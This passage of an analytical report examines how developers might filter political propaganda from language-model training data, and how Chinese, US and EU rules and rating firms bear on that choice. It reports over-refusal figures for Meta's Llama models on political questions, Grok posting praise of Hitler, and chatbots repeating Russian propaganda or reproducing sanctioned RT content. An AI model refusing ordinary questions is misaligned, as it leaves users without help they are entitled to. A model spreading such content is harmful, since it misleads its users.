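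*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar list of 25 techniques to parliamentary debates. At least one technique appeared in 50.0% of the sentences from Bulgaria's parliament and 46.3% of those from Poland's. The debates had about 66 marked passages per 100 sentences in Bulgarian and 68 in Polish, compared with about 35 in the 2019 news articles, most of which came from outlets chosen for their reputation as propagandistic. The longer list and the choice of heated topics, such as abortion and military aid to Ukraine, account for some of the difference. Even so, a filter that counted techniques might well remove parliamentary transcripts before it removed propaganda sites.

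### Whether it is false

If propaganda is defined as false text, a filter needs a reliable verdict on the claims in each document, and fact-checkers have examined only a tiny share of the claims on the web. The definition works for outright fabrications, but it misses propaganda that relies on true claims, and it can't classify promises or statements of values, which are neither true nor false. The filter would also remove honest mistakes and outdated science.

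Even researchers who study wartime disinformation don't identify propaganda by falsity alone. *HQP* (2023) describes a dataset of tweets about the war in Ukraine. Its annotators were told to do a quick fact-check where necessary, but also to label slogans and hashtags as propaganda if they spread a pro-Russian-government stance, whether or not they made a factual claim.

A document can also repeat a false claim in order to report or rebut it. When two trained coders disagreed about whether a search result supported a Russian propaganda narrative, Tonneau and colleagues had a third coder decide. The third coder chose "not support" in 62% of these cases, so the coders more often erred by reading endorsement into a document that only raised the narrative. Language models made the same mistake. A filter that did so would delete some of the best material for teaching a model what is wrong with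 the claim.

### Whether a government coordinated it

To test for coordination, a developer needs the government's scripts, or some way to infer them, and then looks for the same wording in the corpus. Waight and colleagues used a Chinese collection from an earlier search, which covered about 10 million newspaper articles published between 2012 and 2022 and identified those that had probably followed a central directive.

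This test is the only one of the four designed to catch a scripted story in a commercial newspaper, and it requires no judgement about truth or tone. It treats shared wording as evidence of coordination, so it can make errors when the wording spread by imitation or quotation. Hundreds of newspapers also print the same news agency report without any government's involvement, so somebody has to establish who wrote the original.

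The test misses articles that editors write themselves after the government tells them which line to take. It also misses self-censorship. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their data capture only some of the state's direct intervention and almost none of its indirect effects.

Timing is a practical difficulty. A developer who has no scripts and must infer them from repetition should do this before removing duplicates.

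### How far trained people agree

A classifier learns its definition from labelled examples, so disagreement between the people who label them limits how precise it can be. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of documents on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. When two research assistants judged whether pairs of Chinese documents involved copying, they agreed on 88.2% of pairs. They would have agreed on about 65% by chance, so kappa was only 0.66.

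Studies in which people mark passages often measure agreement with gamma (γ), which also reflects whether they marked the same stretch of text. Gamma is strict, and its values can't be compared directly with kappa values.

Two more sources help show which judgements are hard. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) had people decide whether whole articles were propaganda. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) compared sorting propaganda tweets by technique with sorting them by purpose.

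| Judgement | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is this article propaganda? | *When Agents Persuade* | κ = 0.81 and 0.85 |
| Does one of these documents copy from the other, or both from a third? | Waight and colleagues | κ = 0.66 |
| Which technique does this propaganda tweet use? | Stähelin and colleagues | κ = 0.59 |
| Which purpose does this propaganda tweet serve? | Stähelin and colleagues | κ = 0.31 |
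| Which passages use a propaganda technique? | Da San Martino and colleagues | γ = 0.30 and 0.34 |
| Which passages use one, and which technique is it? | Da San Martino and colleagues | γ = 0.24 and 0.28 |
| Does this document support or oppose environmental protection? | Ceron and colleagues | κ = 0.89 |
| Does it support or oppose an open foreign policy? | Ceron and colleagues | κ = 0.54 |
| Does it support or oppose a restrictive financial policy? | Ceron and colleagues | κ = 0.48 |

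The high agreement on whole articles is encouraging, because a corpus filter also has to keep or drop whole documents. It comes from only 200 articles, though, and a web corpus may contain many more borderline cases.

Among the judgements measured by kappa, annotators agreed least about a tweet's purpose, which is central to most of the scholarly definitions. Stähelin and colleagues say that their annotators often disagreed because several purposes were plausible at once. The annotators were sorting tweets already labelled as propaganda, so the figure does not measure how well people can tell whether a text has a propagandistic purpose at all. I expect that to be easier than sorting by purpose in obvious cases, and no easier in the rest.

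Annotators disagreed about passages mostly because one missed what the other had marked. After discussion, the teams in the 2019 study kept 53% of the 11,122 passages that only one person had marked. A single annotator would therefore miss many passages, and a classifier trained on that person's labels would learn to miss them too.

Published figures are often higher because they compare each annotator with the final labels, which the annotators helped to shape. On that basis, gamma ranged from 0.42 to 0.76 in the 2019 study, and *ProBel* (2026) reports 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) reports an average of 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. None of these figures measures how often two people working alone would make the same decision.

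In Ceron and colleagues' study, two annotators labelled 200 documents, and their agreement averaged 0.655 across eight policy areas. Foreign policy, which state media often cover, was among the hardest areas to agree on. A developer should measure agreement separately for each subject a filter covers, because decisions on some subjects can be nearly arbitrary even when the average is good.

### Four documents and four tests

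Applied to the four documents, the tests would give roughly these results:

| Document | Publisher | Techniques | Falsity | Government coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine page | Remove if the list covers all state bodies | Remove if it uses slogans or fear | Keep | Remove |
| Broadcaster's accurate earthquake report | Remove | Keep if plainly worded | Keep | Keep unless officials scripted or selected it |
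| Party manifesto | Keep unless the list includes parties | Remove | Keep most of it | Keep |
| Covertly scripted story | Keep | Keep if plainly worded | Keep if accurate | Remove |

Only the coordination test reliably removes the scripted story, but it also removes the vaccine page. Adding a concealment condition could separate the two. The filter would then drop government-written text only where the page presents it as someone else's work. The ministry signs its vaccine page, so that page would stay.

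This condition fits the common objection that propaganda deceives readers about its source. It fits language models less well, because openly official text can influence a model too, and the model's answer usually won't mention where the view came from. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering. A developer worried about slanted answers has little reason to exempt signed government text in general, and may do better to exempt particular subjects, such as health advice and emergency warnings.

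A workable rule might then drop a document if most of its text matches news that a government wrote or selected for publication, unless the document gives health, safety or legal information, or quotes the news to discuss it. Annotators could apply most of this consistently, but they would have the most trouble with the exception for discussion, judging by the coders who mistook mention for endorsement.

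### The vaccine-schedule case

The exemption for health information matters because public health bodies seem to influence models in the same way as state media. Their vaccine schedules are official, standardised and widely copied. Waight and colleagues collected 1,128 recommendations for childhood vaccine doses from 59 countries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at what age in months a child should receive each dose.

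The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language, so the researchers concentrated on 487 recommendations that differed from the American ones. If official text influences the answers, a country's own schedule should appear more often when the country has a larger share of its language's speakers, because its health ministry then supplies more of the text on the subject in that language. The results fit this prediction: GPT-4o gave the national schedule an estimated 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time for a country with 98%.

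This evidence is weaker than the Llama 2 experiment, because nobody changed the training data, and even the higher figure means the model was usually wrong. But it suggests that if a filter for standardised official wording removed a health ministry's schedule, a model would probably give parents in that country the American schedule even more often.

### Rival governments and one's own

Critics can fairly object that definitions of propaganda tend to cover what rival states produce but not what the author's own state does. *HQP* openly states that its annotators had to disregard any propaganda that did not favour the Russian government. That is reasonable in a dataset about Russian propaganda, but a classifier trained on it would learn to recognise propaganda from only one side.

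The restriction also affects what counts as an error. Stähelin and colleagues used tweets from this dataset, and their models wrongly flagged some that contained terms such as "closethesky" and "sendnatotoukraine". These are campaign slogans, so a rule based on techniques could count the same flags as correct.

Annotators can introduce a similar bias without being told to. In preliminary trials, Da San Martino and colleagues found that untrained people were unlikely to recognise propaganda when they agreed with it, which is one reason the team hired professionals.

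A coordination test can answer the objection because its wording need not mention any country. Researchers can search any country's newspapers for text that its government wrote. Research on propaganda techniques has a precedent for covering several governments. Piskorski and colleagues describe DIPROMATS, a dataset of about 21,000 tweets built to study propaganda from authorities in China, Russia, the United States and the European Union.

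The reply is right about the wording, but an even-handed rule can still give uneven results. Waight and colleagues chose China partly because researchers can trace its scripting of news. A government that influences the press through private briefings, advertising budgets or friendly owners leaves much less matching text. For many countries, nobody has collected scripts to search for, so a count of zero may only mean that nobody has looked.

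A developer that uses this test should also run it on its own government's output and publish the number of matches for each country. The search will probably find press releases that local newspapers reprinted almost unchanged. If the developer exempts those, it has to exempt reprinted press releases from Beijing and Moscow too.

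## Who sets the rules now

China orders developers to delete some political content before training. When the United States government buys models, its requirements mainly concern their answers. The European Union bans the distribution of certain Russian outlets, but the ban doesn't mention models. Otherwise, companies decide for themselves what to filter, sometimes using ratings bought from outside firms.

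| Who | Rule or tool | Does it reach training data? | Does it reach outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese regulators | Measures of 2023 and national standards of 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| US federal government | Order on "woke AI" and purchasing guidance, both 2025 | Only through documents and optional questions | Yes, for models that agencies buy |
| European Union | Sanctions on RT, Sputnik and other outlets | Apparently untested | Probably, if a chatbot passes on their content |
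| Estonia | Public benchmark of resistance to Russian propaganda | No | It measures them but imposes no penalty |
| AI companies | Their own policies | Yes, but they publish little about it | Yes |
| NewsGuard, a rating firm | Ratings of news sites | Possibly | Yes, mainly through web search |

### China's sampling rules

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power. Article 7 requires developers to use lawful sources of training data and to improve the data's accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

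The measures contain no numerical limits, so regulators set them in technical standards. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* traces the rules on data sources in an earlier version of these requirements to Article 7 of the measures, and the rules on content to Articles 4 and 7.

The current version is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. A company that offers a service must process its training data in this order:

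1. Before collecting from a source, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content includes "illegal and unhealthy information", it may not collect from that source.
2. After collecting, it samples again and rejects the source if the share exceeds 5%.
3. It filters all the remaining data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

An appendix describes how to assess the result. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of prohibited content. Keyword searches or classifiers then test at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of what they test must pass. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it every week.

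"Illegal and unhealthy information" covers 29 types of content, including copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and age discrimination. The political ones are mostly in a group of eight that the standard describes as violating socialist core values:

- incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or "harming the national image"
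- incitement of separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws or regulations prohibit

The rest of that group covers terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography. "Harming the national image" is much broader than incitement, since it could include an accurate report of a food-safety scandal. The standard doesn't define the phrase, so the people who choose the keywords and label the examples largely decide what it covers.

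The 5% limit is severe because it applies to whole sources. If 6% of a newspaper's articles contain prohibited content, the company has to discard the other 94% too. A paper that regularly criticised the Chinese government could easily exceed the limit.

But a "source" can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If a company treated a large open dataset as one source, millions of harmless pages could offset that newspaper's articles, and the dataset might pass. The articles would then reach the third step, where a filter should remove only those with prohibited content. How a company divides its data into sources could therefore matter as much as the 5% figure.

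A corpus can pass the final check with a fair amount of prohibited content still in it. In a collection as large as the Chinese part of CulturaX, the open corpus that Waight and colleagues searched, a 4% failure rate would mean about 7.6 million failing documents. That is more than twice the number they matched to state-coordinated news, although many of the failures would be unrelated to politics. A sample of 4,000 measures the overall rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but it gives little information about any single rare category.

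None of the categories covers Chinese government propaganda, except perhaps "false and harmful information", if a company were willing to risk that interpretation. Deleting text that criticises the state while keeping text that the state scripted would increase the scripted share of the data. The standard also requires companies that use foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but gives no ratio. The word that the State Administration for Market Regulation uses for "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which produce much of the Chinese-language text written outside the mainland's censorship.

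Separate rules for outputs require at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 types of risk. These are the 29 used for training data and two that concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services. The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot comply by having its model refuse all political questions.

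These output rules make it hard to infer what a Chinese company deleted from its pretraining data. A model might not answer a question about a national leader because it never learned the answer, because post-training taught it to refuse, or because a separate program blocked the reply.

It's unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation classes it as recommended, not mandatory, but the standard's introduction links it to the filing and registration of AI services, which gives companies a strong reason to comply. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the American research centre that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

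A companion standard covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET published a translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, with an introduction that describes the draft's idea of safety as including censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. China finalised the standard in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text when it published the translation.

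The rules apply to services in mainland China, but they can also affect users elsewhere. Several of the companies that helped draft the main standard also release models for anyone to download. If a company trains one model for use in China and abroad, a user in Brazil gets a model trained on the filtered corpus, even if nobody applies the Chinese output rules there.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

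On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when asked for facts, and they must be politically neutral. Under the second principle, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

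The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. The budget office dropped the example when it restated the principles in December 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

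Agencies must ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, and documents summarizing the model, system or data. These documents often describe the training process, but the guidance doesn't require a breakdown of the corpus by source or political leaning.

An agency may ask for more if it thinks that it needs to. The optional questions include:

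- what the developer did during pretraining and post-training that would affect the factual accuracy of outputs
- whether any training took place outside the United States, and in which country
- what the developer changed to comply with another government's regulations
- how the seller tested for political bias, for instance with pairs of matching prompts on political topics

The first of these, listed under "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", is the part of the guidance that comes closest to addressing political filtering. An agency could use it to ask whether a developer had deleted particular outlets from its training data. But Vought also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing sellers to disclose sensitive technical data, and a developer might well argue that a list of excluded domains qualifies.

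The third question could require a company to tell one government that it had removed text because of another government's rules. A Chinese company that deleted text under the 5% rule would have to say so if an American agency asked. So would a European company that removed RT because it believed EU sanctions required it.

Neither the order nor the guidance calls for deleting or adding documents. It is less clear whether a political filter would break the neutrality principle. If a developer removed one party's opinion columns to make the model favour the other party, that would seem to be intentionally encoding a partisan judgement, even though the developer did it through the corpus. A quality filter that removed the same columns by accident would probably not count, because the principle covers only intentional acts. A developer that published its filter might also argue that users could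 readily see the judgement.

The requirements don't apply to national security systems, although the guidance encourages agencies to follow them there, or to models obtained under a free open-source licence, which need only a check before use. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them, so a commentary in Lawfare goes too far in saying that these contracts get a "free pass". The commentary also questions how a model can establish that an analysis is accurate, which the guidance doesn't explain.

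Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It does not directly apply to models sold to the public, but a company that wants federal contracts may not want to train a separate model for them.

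### European sanctions and an Estonian test

The EU banned RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets, in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has since banned others. The regulation forbids operators from broadcasting the outlets' content or doing anything to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" its broadcast, including through internet services. RT's French branch challenged the ban, and the EU's General Court upheld it in July 2022.

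Nobody wrote the ban with language models in mind, and no court seems to have decided whether it covers training. Copying an RT article into a private corpus doesn't transmit it to the public, so on a plain reading training alone is probably outside the ban. However, in DFRLab's test, a Meta model reproduced an RT article from January 2023 almost word for word, and a regulator could argue that a company offering such a model in Europe is helping to distribute RT. Because that argument concerns the model's outputs, the company could meet it by blocking the reproduction without changing the corpus.

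Campaigners have also focused on outputs. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, found that most of the chatbots it tested would supply material from sanctioned outlets. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), the organisation wants the EU to investigate whether OpenAI is meeting its duties to limit disinformation, and to start proceedings against other companies.

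The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't specify which political sources to exclude. A developer that deletes the Russian state outlet RT from its corpus is therefore making its own decision, even if it cites the EU's sanctions on RT as the reason.

Estonia publishes scores instead. The Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* is a public leaderboard of how well language models perform in Estonian. One of its six benchmarks tests resistance to propaganda. A model's overall score is the simple average of the benchmarks it has taken, so skipping the propaganda test would carry no penalty.

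The test used 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, worded in neutral, biased and manipulative ways. The institute tested 60 models without web search and scored each answer from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* Anthropic's Claude models took the top places, and the French company Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the institute judged all four Mistral models likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers.

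A Claude model did the scoring, which is a reason for caution about Claude's lead, since a model may give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own. Experts from Propastop, an organisation that works against disinformation, validated the scoring. That should reduce the problem, but a second judge from another company would be a better check.

It is also not entirely clear what a high score means. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) quotes the institute's aim as measuring whether models avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its narratives. The Decoder describes the test as measuring whether a model can spot and reject propaganda, which is a different ability. A model that declined to discuss who started a war would fit the first description but not the second.

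The test can't show whether a low score comes from the pretraining corpus or from post-training. Mistral could probably raise its models' scores by fine-tuning them on good rebuttals, without deleting any Russian articles from the corpus. The test also covers only Russian narratives, so a model that repeated another government's propaganda would lose no points.

### What the companies disclose

The largest American developers have published a fair amount about political bias, but nearly all of it is about outputs and post-training. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left and blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet. But the improvements it announced were in the model's behaviour, with Llama 4 refusing fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta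 did not describe any change to the political mix of its training data.

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which tested its models' answers to about 500 questions on 100 topics. A month later, Anthropic explained in *Measuring political bias in Claude* that it encourages even-handed answers through reinforcement learning and its chatbot's standing instructions. Neither company reported filtering political opinion out of pretraining data. Anthropic's published work on pretraining filters concerns weapons.

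Even so, the companies' quality filters almost certainly change the share of political text in their training data, as such filters did in the experiments by Wettig and colleagues. The companies may also block some propaganda sites without announcing it. Tilde, a Latvian company, is unusual in having published its reasons for blocking pro-Kremlin sites.

The most ambitious public plan came from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and is now part of SpaceX. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Elon Musk, who controls the company, called this false and accused Grok of repeating "legacy media". A few days later, he said xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result.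 He also asked users of X, his social network, to submit "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true.

Such a rewrite would go much further than a filter, which leaves the surviving documents as their authors wrote them. Every document in the rewritten corpus, including those no filter would have removed, would reflect one model's judgement of what is true and what is missing. That model would have learned from the text that Musk considered unreliable.

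xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, only weeks after the announcement. The company's later description of the model lists public internet data, data from outside suppliers, users and contractors, and data that xAI generated itself. It mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents, but no general rewrite. "Internally generated data" could include rewritten documents, though many developers generate training text for reasons that have nothing to do with politics.

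That same month, after Grok had posted praise of Hitler, Musk said he had spent hours trying to correct its politics through its system prompt. He blamed "garbage" in the underlying model and promised to train a future one on more selective data. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by Grok and the closest thing to a public product of the plan. An encyclopaedia is a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, and the launch doesn't show that xAI retrained a model on Grokipedia. There seems to be no public account of a finished rewrite, or any comparison of models trained with and without one.

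### NewsGuard's ratings and the FTC

A developer that doesn't want to rate thousands of news sites itself can buy ratings. NewsGuard, an American company founded in 2018, employs journalists to score sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false claims and whether it discloses its owners. It licenses the scores to advertisers and technology companies. Microsoft licenses the scores and has used them in its search engine, where they can affect which web pages a chatbot selects.

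NewsGuard also offers its data to AI companies for training. A developer could use the scores to drop every site below some threshold from a pretraining corpus, but no large developer seems to have said that it does this. The firm also tests chatbots and publishes the results, which gives it a second kind of influence. The Decoder cites one such test, in which Mistral's rate of misinformation was 36.67%. NewsGuard therefore sells data to an industry whose products it also grades, which is relevant to anyone buying the data.

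Conservative critics say NewsGuard's ratings penalise right-leaning outlets, while NewsGuard says it applies the same criteria to every site. The dispute reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. In May 2025 the agency demanded records of NewsGuard's rating system, methods, journalistic materials and communications, as well as lists of employees and rated entities going back to 2018. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the FTC also attached a condition to the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, that in effect barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services.

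NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was violating the company's rights to free speech and to protection from unreasonable searches. The complaint (NewsGuard, 2026) cites a Supreme Court opinion that it is not the government's role to "un-bias" private expression. It also quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on using the agency's coercive power to make online publishers "Do what we say". NewsGuard wanted a court to declare both the demand and the merger condition unconstitutional (MediaPost, *NewsGuard Sues FTC, Claims Omnicom/IPG Condition Unconstitutional*).

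The FTC replied that it was investigating possible collusion in digital advertising. According to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026), the agency said that NewsGuard could not show retaliation and had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks. The FTC is concerned that advertising agencies, which are supposed to compete, might agree to use a shared set of ratings to withhold money from the same outlets.

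In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three large advertising agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and settled with them. The agencies agreed not to collude in using NewsGuard or other ratings firms to control where they buy advertising. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the FTC then closed its investigation of NewsGuard, telling the court that the settlement had made it unnecessary. The FTC also withdrew its demand for records, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*.

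A court refused NewsGuard's request for an injunction, and in June 2026 the company asked an appeals court to reverse the decision. MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the FTC's investigation had succeeded in restricting its speech by imposing costs. In a similar case, a different judge blocked the FTC's demand for records from Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, and the FTC appealed.

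Both sides have a point, because they are partly addressing different issues. Competitors who agree on a boycott can break competition law no matter which list they use, and the April settlement targets such agreements. The Omnicom condition is harder to defend on that ground because it restricts which ratings a single company may use even when it acts alone.

None of these orders binds an AI developer. But if several laboratories adopted one blocklist of news sites, perhaps to share the cost of maintaining it, American regulators could treat that as the same kind of agreement they pursued in advertising. A laboratory that chose its sources independently would have a stronger defence, although the Omnicom condition suggests that even this might not satisfy the FTC if the laboratory needed the agency's approval for a merger.

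## Judging whether the decision is legitimate

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision for people who disagree with it. Suppose three organisations delete the same 500 news sites from the same corpus and train the same model on the rest. The first is a company obeying a law that binds every developer, the second is a company that made the choice itself and told nobody, and the third is a public institute that publishes the list of sites, its reasons and the remaining text. If the deletion was a mistake, all three made the same mistake, but people who disagree with it might still have good reason to accept it as legitimate from one organisation and not from another.

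### Being right and having the right to decide

Whether a decision is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is correct. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021) gives two examples. People can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial even if they think the court should have convicted. An unelected dictator who donates food during a famine does the right thing, but the decision still isn't legitimate. The two questions are connected, though, because people have reason to stop accepting a procedure that keeps producing abhorrent decisions.

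"Legitimate" also has two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a power is legitimate if the people under it believe that it is. In the normative sense, it has to meet some standard of justification, whatever people believe. The normative sense is more useful for judging a secret filter, which does well by the descriptive standard because people don't object to deletions they don't know about.

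Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, prefers the sociological sense of legitimacy but gives a warning that applies to either sense. Social media let far more people publish, but the public still came to question a few companies' right to set the rules. Likewise, a developer could show that a filter made its model more accurate without explaining why the developer should get to choose.

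*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should hold models to a fixed minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and leave room for different values beyond it. This standard works well for fabricated news, but somebody still has to rule on disputed claims. The lawfulness requirement, read literally, would also support a Chinese developer that deleted criticism of the state.

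Users can't decide this for themselves either. A doctor can explain a treatment's risks and let each patient choose, but Nyrup points out that this doesn't work when one decision sets the balance for a whole population. Filtering a pretraining corpus is a clear case, because the same deletions affect everyone who uses the model.

### Mill's argument about suppressed opinions

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill calls the power to silence an opinion illegitimate in itself. He argues that the best government has no more right to it than the worst, and that public support doesn't make it legitimate.

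Mill opposed suppressing opinions mostly because of what listeners lose. The suppressed opinion might be true, or partly true in a way that supplies something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never hear it defended tend to hold the right view without knowing the grounds for it. Mill also thought they should hear the opposing case from people who believe it. A model trained without one side's columns would learn that side's views mainly from its critics' summaries, which is very close to what Mill warned against.

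The objection that a corpus filter silences nobody is more convincing for writers than for readers. A columnist can keep writing and the newspaper's site stays up, but someone who gets most of their political information from a chatbot may never visit it. Mill thought that suppressing an opinion robs those who dissent from it even more than those who hold it.

The argument applies fully to a law that binds every developer, because users then have no other model to turn to. It is weaker against a single company, provided competitors keep the sites it deletes and users know about the difference. It is weakest against the public institute, because readers can use its published list to see what is missing and where to find it. But if ministers chose the institute's list, publishing it wouldn't answer Mill's objection.

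### What American law protects

In the United States, the First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech because of the views it expresses, and it also protects readers of foreign propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. A federal law ordering developers to delete a foreign broadcaster's content from their training data would face a similar objection.

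The most relevant recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts and required them to explain removals. Texas said openly that it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints. The Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects a business that compiles other people's speech into its own expressive product, even if it leaves out only a few items, and that a state may not interfere to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". The Court relied on earlier cases about a newspaper, a utility's newsletter, cable channels and a parade.

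The ruling may not protect developers' freedom to filter, or stop a state from ordering them to put the text back. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered, and its guidance concerned the main feeds of sites such as Facebook and YouTube. A feed displays the posts a platform selected, whereas users never see a training corpus, and the model trained on it reproduces few of its documents. Choosing training text would resemble choosing articles for a newspaper if a court regarded the model as the expressive product, but not if it regarded the corpus as raw material. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a model's outputs are protected expression, which would help developers, but courts are still considering that question.

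Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells a language model to remove "hateful" content and lets the model determine what that means. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, lists this as a possible exception to the ruling, along with decisions directed by foreign executives. A similar doubt would apply to a developer that asks a classifier to remove "propaganda" without defining it.

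*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) interprets the Supreme Court's NetChoice ruling as mainly protecting platforms when they enforce their own content guidelines. On that reading, a company with a secret filter and no written rule would have a weaker claim to protection than one that had published its policy.

Under American law, the mandate is therefore hard to defend, while the company's choice is fairly easy to defend. *Moody* offers little guidance on a public institute, because the speakers in that case were private. Also, the company's right protects it only against the government. It gives users no reason to accept the company's choice, and it doesn't exist in that form in most of the countries where people use the model.

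The mandate has a clear advantage in public participation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that people in a democracy can contact legislators, comment on draft rules and serve on juries, whereas few developers give the public any meaningful part in shaping models. An elected legislature therefore has the best claim to speak for the public, but it is also the body Mill and the American courts would least want choosing which opinions to delete. A legislature could avoid much of this conflict by requiring developers to disclose their political filters and leaving the choice of text to them.

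### Tools that a censor could use

Political filtering matters more when a few developers supply most people's chatbots. *Position*, an August 2026 paper by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, cites a six-country survey in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% of respondents in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The main use was looking for information. Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers who develop safety methods for models are also unintentionally supplying tools for censorship and manipulation.

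Ball and Hackemann admit that societies disagree about where free speech ends, so they define misuse narrowly, as something that either violates internationally recognised human rights or serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They are concerned about companies as well as states.

They compare pretraining with two other points at which a censor could act. Filtering the corpus is hardest because it requires access to the training pipeline, a great deal of computing power and skilled staff. Post-training requires less, and changing a chatbot's hidden instructions takes almost no resources. But they call the effect of pretraining filters "fundamental", that of post-training "persistent" and that of controls on the running system "superficial". They argue that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining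 data unless post-training or the user's prompt supplies it.

Ball and Hackemann draw their evidence mainly from China. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and building lists of keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe for training. Ball and Hackemann add that strict rules can spread, because a company that wants access to a large market may apply that market's restrictions to all its users to avoid the cost of separate versions.

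This evidence shows that censors filter training data, but not that safety research made this possible, since keyword lists are much older than language models. Ball and Hackemann's argument is stronger for classifiers. The best-scoring classifier in Anthropic's weapons study worked from a written description of the forbidden content, and a censor could write a different description.

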